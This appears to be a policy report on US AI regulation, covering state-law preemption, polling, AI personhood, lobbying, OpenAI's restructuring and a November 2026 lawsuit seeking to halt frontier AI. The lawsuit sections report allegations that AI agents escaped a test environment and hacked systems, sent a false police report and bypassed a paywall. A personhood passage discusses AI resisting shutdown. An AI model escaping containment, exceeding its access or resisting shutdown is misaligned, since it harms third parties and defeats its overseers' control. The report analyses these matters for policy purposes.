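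The letter's signatories replied that states had deliberately written their few regulatory laws to match one another. That is mostly true of the frontier safety laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the three state laws share most of their structure, and a company can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The figure of 131 also covers state AI laws on every subject, many of which the draft would not affect.

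CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

California's AB 2013 better supports the concern for small firms. It requires model developers to publish summaries of their training data and has no size threshold, so a start-up has the same duty as Google. The draft would override that law and require transparency only from frontier developers. But California could also fix the problem by exempting small firms. The frontier safety laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than most start-ups can afford.

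Supporters of preemption also argue that AI development is by nature a national matter. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that developers build the most advanced systems "in one state" and people use them "in all 50". If California dictates how a company trains a model, that rule affects people in Texas who had no vote on it. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

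Bullock also argues, on practical grounds, that a federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could address weaknesses in Illinois and California law. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but xAI can comply with a cursory one.

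This is a strong argument for a federal law, but not for forbidding states to go further. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption clause meant it would do more harm than good as written.

The last argument concerns China. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warning against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork". A year earlier, Branch had called the arms race "manufactured" and said there was no evidence that consumer protection and competitiveness were incompatible. The dispute depends on how much state laws slow American developers, which neither of them measured.

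### Where development ends

The draft's effect on the states would depend on the distinction between development and deployment. The letter's signatories argued that this distinction fails in practice because developers can prevent dangerous behaviour only through training. This is overstated, since companies can also filter a model's output, but the signatories noted that developers' own safety frameworks treat such filters as a last line of defence. They also cited California's AB 1064, a children's chatbot bill. It regulated deployment, but critics objected that it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

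Bullock thinks courts would probably judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, the draft would probably override a deployment law if a company could comply only by changing how it develops its model. Bullock considers it nearly certain that the draft would override a Texas law against developing AI to produce illegal deepfakes, but uncertain whether it would override state chatbot laws for children.

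Public Citizen's model bills on election deepfakes and health insurance would probably survive this test, because the first regulates people who distribute a deepfake and the second regulates how insurers use AI. Its bill on children's chatbots would be at greater risk, because a company might have to retrain a model to stop it forming emotional relationships with children.

The draft would also have undone state rules like those Public Citizen had asked Congress to adopt in May 2025, when it recommended mandatory watermarking of AI content and disclosure of training data. According to its sponsors, the draft would have overridden California's training-data law and part of its watermarking law, and replaced the watermarking duty with voluntary standards. Branch's warning about a vacuum therefore still applied to watermarking and training data, though no longer to frontier safety, where the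 draft offered real federal rules.

The signatories also worried about the cost of litigation. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years arguing with a wealthy company about what counts as development. The three-year limit would not solve this problem, because a lawsuit could easily last as long as the ban.

### After the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws protecting minors among those that states would keep, which addresses much of the concern about children's chatbots. The bill was referred to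 two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Then Democrats won the midterm elections. They will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article in Lawfare. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and override only state laws that protect people less. Public Citizen had asked for a federal floor in May 2025, and the June letter repeated the request.

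As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted state AI laws. Trahan has not released the full text of the revised bill, and the version introduced in July will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. A new bill would have to define "more protective", which may be difficult when, for example, one law requires faster reports and another better audits. It would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The executive order remains in place, and no court has settled how far it can reach.

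### The coalition and Public Citizen's share

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised the June 2026 letter and has led a campaign against the earlier moratorium proposals. More than 130 groups signed, including large unions such as the Service Employees International Union and the American Federation of Teachers, consumer groups, musicians' and writers' organisations, and parents' groups. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, signed alongside the digital-rights group Access Now. The list also includes the Minnesota House and Senate, presumably because individual members signed, so it is only a rough guide to who formally backed the letter.

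Public Citizen contributed testimony, public statements and its signature, but none of this shows that it changed the outcome. Half of the 260 state lawmakers were Republicans, which probably made them harder for Republican senators to dismiss than a Washington consumer group. The June letter itself attributes the defeat in the defence bill to a revolt by "state legislators, attorneys general, and the public". Trahan's move to a floor matches what Public Citizen wanted, but it came two weeks after an election that gave her party the House, and a wide range of critics had attacked her first draft.

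The group's work in the states may have mattered more, though indirectly. Once a state passed a deepfake law, its legislators had a law of their own to defend against Congress. Beller appealed to that interest when she called the moratorium "a slap in the face" to state legislators who had acted across party lines.

### What the polls measure

Public Citizen also told lawmakers that preemption was unpopular. It published a polling memo, *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, in late 2025 and an expanded one, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, in April 2026. A further version, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, presents largely the same results. The group collected these results from other organisations' polls, including some from Gallup, Pew and Fox News and five from the Artificial Intelligence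 Policy Institute, which advocates regulation.

The memos refer to "dozens of polls conducted over the past decade", but the April version lists about two dozen, the oldest from December 2021. It opens with the claim that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but its own evidence does not support this. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 73 percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development, but only 17 percent said that expert-level AI should never be developed. In an Ipsos poll, 66 percent wanted AI development to slow down, while 76 percent said people need to keep up with it.

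Only two of the polls in the April memo asked about preemption. An Echelon Insights poll for Common Sense Media, which later signed the June 2026 letter, found in May 2025 that nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium, including half of Republicans. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, found in November 2025 that 57 percent opposed preemption through the defence bill and 19 percent supported it. Among Trump voters, 43 percent opposed it, 25 percent supported it and about a third had no view.

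The memos do not include the poll questions, and wording matters on a subject that few people follow closely. Public Citizen describes the YouGov result as opposition to blocking state rules "through military spending legislation". If the question used similar wording, some respondents may have objected to using a defence bill rather than to preemption itself.

Other advocates' polls have similar limits. Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 voters in December 2025 for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of large tech companies, and found two-to-one support for letting states pass their own AI rules. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters, began by asking whether respondents trusted AI companies to prioritise safety, which may have made them less sympathetic to the industry when they answered later questions about regulation.

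Independent surveys support the memos' broader point that Americans want more regulation. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adults, and 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but that majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

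Those surveys do not show who the public wants to regulate AI. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 77 percent of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Those voters could support either Public Citizen's federal floor or a single national standard that overrides state laws. None of the surveys measured support for what Obernolte and Trahan offered in June 2026, stronger federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states.

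## Corporate power: personhood, lobbying and the suit to halt frontier AI

Public Citizen has also challenged AI companies over how they present their products, how they lobby, and OpenAI's legal form. In the November 2026 lawsuit, it challenged their right to build more capable models.

### AI personhood

In *Chatbots Are Not People*, a Public Citizen report of September 2023, Claypool argued that companies deliberately give chatbots names, apparent feelings and a first-person voice because people trust a product more when it seems human. He wanted lawmakers to ban chatbots that pose as people in commercial transactions and to penalise offenders heavily. The report is about deceptive design, but its argument also bears on legal status, because the more a chatbot seems to act for itself, the easier it is for its maker to blame the chatbot for harm.

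AI personhood, the idea that an AI system could hold legal rights or duties of its own, might turn that excuse into a legal defence. Air Canada came close to trying this defence when a passenger relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from its website chatbot and asked for a refund. The Canadian tribunal that decided the case in 2024 understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay. If the chatbot had been a legal person, the passenger might have won a judgment against a program with no money.

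Legal persons can also acquire rights. Public Citizen still campaigns to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let corporations spend without limit on elections.

Idaho and Utah have laws against AI personhood, and an Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would add another. None of Public Citizen's seven model bills covers the subject. The closest is its chatbot disclosure bill, which deals with what customers believe, not liability.

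Some supporters of personhood see it as a way to compensate victims. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. This could help a victim who cannot prove that any human was at fault. But lawmakers could also compensate such victims by making the company liable without proof of fault and requiring it to carry insurance.

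A stronger argument concerns safety. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system whose goals conflict with ours has little reason to cooperate if people can switch it off at will. If it could own property, make contracts and sue, it would have a peaceful way to pursue its goals and something to lose by fighting. The argument assumes that AI systems will have lasting goals of their own. Even if they do, lawmakers could grant such rights and still hold the maker liable, so the safety argument is separate from Public Citizen's worry about blame-shifting.

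### Lobbying and the warning letter

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a public letter warning about AI. Public Citizen's response, *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, accused the companies of fighting at the same time to weaken or block critical safeguards.

Public Citizen has tried to measure the industry's influence by counting lobbyists. It found more than 3,400 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. By August 2026 it was reporting that one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI.

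Such counts rely on the reports that lobbying firms and employers must file every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Each report lists the client, the lobbyists and the issues they worked on, so a researcher can search the issue descriptions for AI and count the names. A lobbyist who raised AI once while working on a farm bill counts as much as one who worked only on AI. Filers give a single sum for all of a client's issues, so it is impossible to tell what the client spent on AI, and they need not state which side the client took. Hospitals, banks, unions and Public Citizen itself also lobby on AI. The figures are good evidence that AI has become a major subject in Washington, though they don't reliably show which side is winning.

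The companies have taken opposite sides in election spending, which appears in separate filings with the FEC. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes strict state regulation and started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

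The hypocrisy charge fits some of the letter's signatories better than others. OpenAI had asked the White House in 2025 for relief from state AI laws, while Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Public Citizen took its objections to Rob Bonta in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and later to Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where the company is incorporated.

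In early 2024 the group asked Bonta to review whether OpenAI still deserved its nonprofit status. It wrote to him again after Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* highlighted Musk's claim that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. The claim was weak evidence on its own, because Musk by then ran a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI had cited both safety and competition as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4.

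On 12 September 2025 Public Citizen urged Bonta and Jennings to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company. A charity whose wealth consists of one company's shares has a financial reason not to slow that company down, even when its mission requires it to.

The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. In return, OpenAI agreed that the foundation would appoint the company's directors and that a safety committee of the foundation's board could stop the release of a model. Public Citizen lost on its main demand, though the conditions meet part of its concern. Former OpenAI employees and many other groups had lobbied the same officials, so it is hard to tell how much Public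 Citizen contributed.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen sued in San Francisco Superior Court with Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, the OpenAI company and foundation, and two SpaceX entities that build AI. Microsoft, which signed the August letter, is not a defendant.

Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint. His co-counsel include Jason Harrow of the firm Gerstein Harrow and Tyler Whitmer of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Harrow and the nonprofit had already defended California's training-data law against a challenge from xAI, in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

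The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

The Associated Press described the aim as stopping new AI models, which is slightly too broad. The first order would let the companies keep selling their existing products and release a new model that was cheaper but no more capable. It still goes well beyond the pause that Claypool and Hunt wanted in 2023, which covered product releases but not the companies' internal research.

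### How the law is meant to reach AI development

California has no statute against building a very capable AI model. But courts read the word "unlawful" in the state's Unfair Competition Law to cover business practices that break almost any other law, so a plaintiff can challenge those practices as unfair competition.

The plaintiffs draw on public nuisance law. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical cases involve pollution or blocked roads, but courts have also applied the law to products, including lead paint. The plaintiffs closely follow the Code's wording when they say that the AI companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use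 of their property, such as computer systems.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
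- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The claim about hacking is the easiest to fit into nuisance law, because a hacked company can show an injury. The claim about developing general intelligence is much harder to fit, because the harm lies in the future and may depend on how the developer builds and contains the system. Yet the order the plaintiffs want depends heavily on claims about development, because a court that found only the hacking unlawful could order better containment and let development continue.

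The plaintiffs also argue that the practices are "unfair", according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary on the complaint. California courts disagree about what counts as unfair. Under one common test, a judge weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness, which here would mean comparing the benefits of future AI with the chance of a disaster.

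A private plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law can win an injunction or the return of money or property, but not damages. These plaintiffs want an injunction, so the bar on damages does not hinder them.

### The right to sue

California voters narrowed the law in 2004, after lawyers had used it to extract settlements from small businesses. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the practice it is suing over. The four groups argue that they had to divert resources from other planned work because of the companies' advancing models. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable, in particular, shifted resources to deal with AI risks. News accounts of the complaint do not describe any of the four as a victim of hacking.

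California precedent supports this argument. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could have standing because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy, provided that the work served the association's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter. In a 2024 case about the abortion drug mifepristone, the US Supreme Court ruled that a group cannot gain standing simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. This difference may be one reason the plaintiffs chose a state court.

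Public Citizen still has to show what it lost. The companies can reply that it has campaigned on AI since 2023 and was doing its normal work. The Foundation's published accounts would not settle this, because the plaintiff is the lobbying arm. Public Citizen would probably need staff records and evidence of the projects it gave up.

### Incidents and warnings as evidence

The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint opens with the allegation that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took days to discover the escape. They also allege that agents got into a government health database, sent police a false report and bypassed a paywall around election data.

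These allegations vary in seriousness and in how well other evidence supports them. Hetzscholdt notes that OpenAI has acknowledged the July incident and that outside researchers have investigated it. Getting around a paywall, however, is far from catastrophic. The incidents named at the start of the complaint involve only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the plaintiffs will need either further incidents or a persuasive argument based on risk against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

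The plaintiffs quote the companies as evidence of the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely it is, since Amodei's figure is a personal estimate and securities law encourages companies to disclose even remote risks.

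The plaintiffs' quotation from Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, is weaker still. They write that he "announced" in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, about an earlier suit to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii, quotes the same remark at greater length, including the words "sort of", and concedes that Altman was probably joking.

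In August Public Citizen treated the industry's warnings as a reason to distrust it. In November it adopted those warnings, writing in a complaint, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The two positions are compatible, because a company can sincerely fear its product and still lobby against rules that would cost it money. But the companies' lawyers could exploit the tension between them, because a judge should give executives' warnings less weight if they exaggerate danger for commercial or political reasons.

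Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems substantial but also objects to the plaintiffs' inference that developers cannot control their models because they do not fully understand them. People use medicines and aircraft without being able to predict everything about them, because testing and monitoring keep the risk tolerable. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the July agents escaped a test environment built to contain them. That shows one company's safeguards failed, but it does not show that no company could build adequate ones.

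### Obstacles to a halt

Before the suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were sceptical of going to court to prevent an AI disaster. A California judge can forbid a nuisance before it happens, but usually wants proof that the harm is likely, not just possible.

The companies will probably also argue that the decision belongs to lawmakers. California judges can decline to decide unfair-competition cases that would draw them into complex economic policy or a regulator's work. The state has already legislated on frontier AI through SB 53, which does not forbid development. The plaintiffs can answer that a law requiring companies to report dangers doesn't permit them to create a nuisance.

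A court order would have to be clear enough to obey, and the phrase "more capable" is too vague. A new model may be better at mathematics and worse at writing, or it may be equally good but cost a tenth as much to run, which would let a company run ten times as many agents for the same money. The court would need a test of capability and someone to apply it, probably for years.

The order would not bind other developers, including Chinese ones, so stopping five companies might reduce the danger by less than the plaintiffs hope. This matters more if the judge weighs the order's benefits than if the judge looks only at whether these defendants are breaking the law.

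In September 2026 a different plaintiff made the opposite accusation, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had illegally agreed to slow AI down, possibly to the detriment of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A court order would let the companies stop together without making an agreement among themselves.

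### Responses and parallel cases

Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no ruling or response filed in court as of 13 November. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published five days later, reported no further step. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so one can't infer anything about their defence from their silence in November.

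OpenAI has said more about a similar request from Florida, which sued the company in June. In September, the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted safety policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. Both requests would let development continue under certain conditions. The first order the nonprofits seek, as reported, sets no conditions, which makes it harder to win.

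Bonta sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court on 16 November, four days after Public Citizen did (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the same Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, but Bonta doesn't need to show diverted resources, because the law authorises the attorney general to sue for the public. He can also seek civil penalties, which private groups cannot.

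Bonta's account of the July attack is less dramatic than the nonprofits'. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blames OpenAI for using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. If he wins, the nonprofits could cite a ruling that an AI company's carelessness created a public nuisance. But his theory also implies that better safeguards could have prevented the attack, and the companies could use that to argue that a halt is unnecessary.
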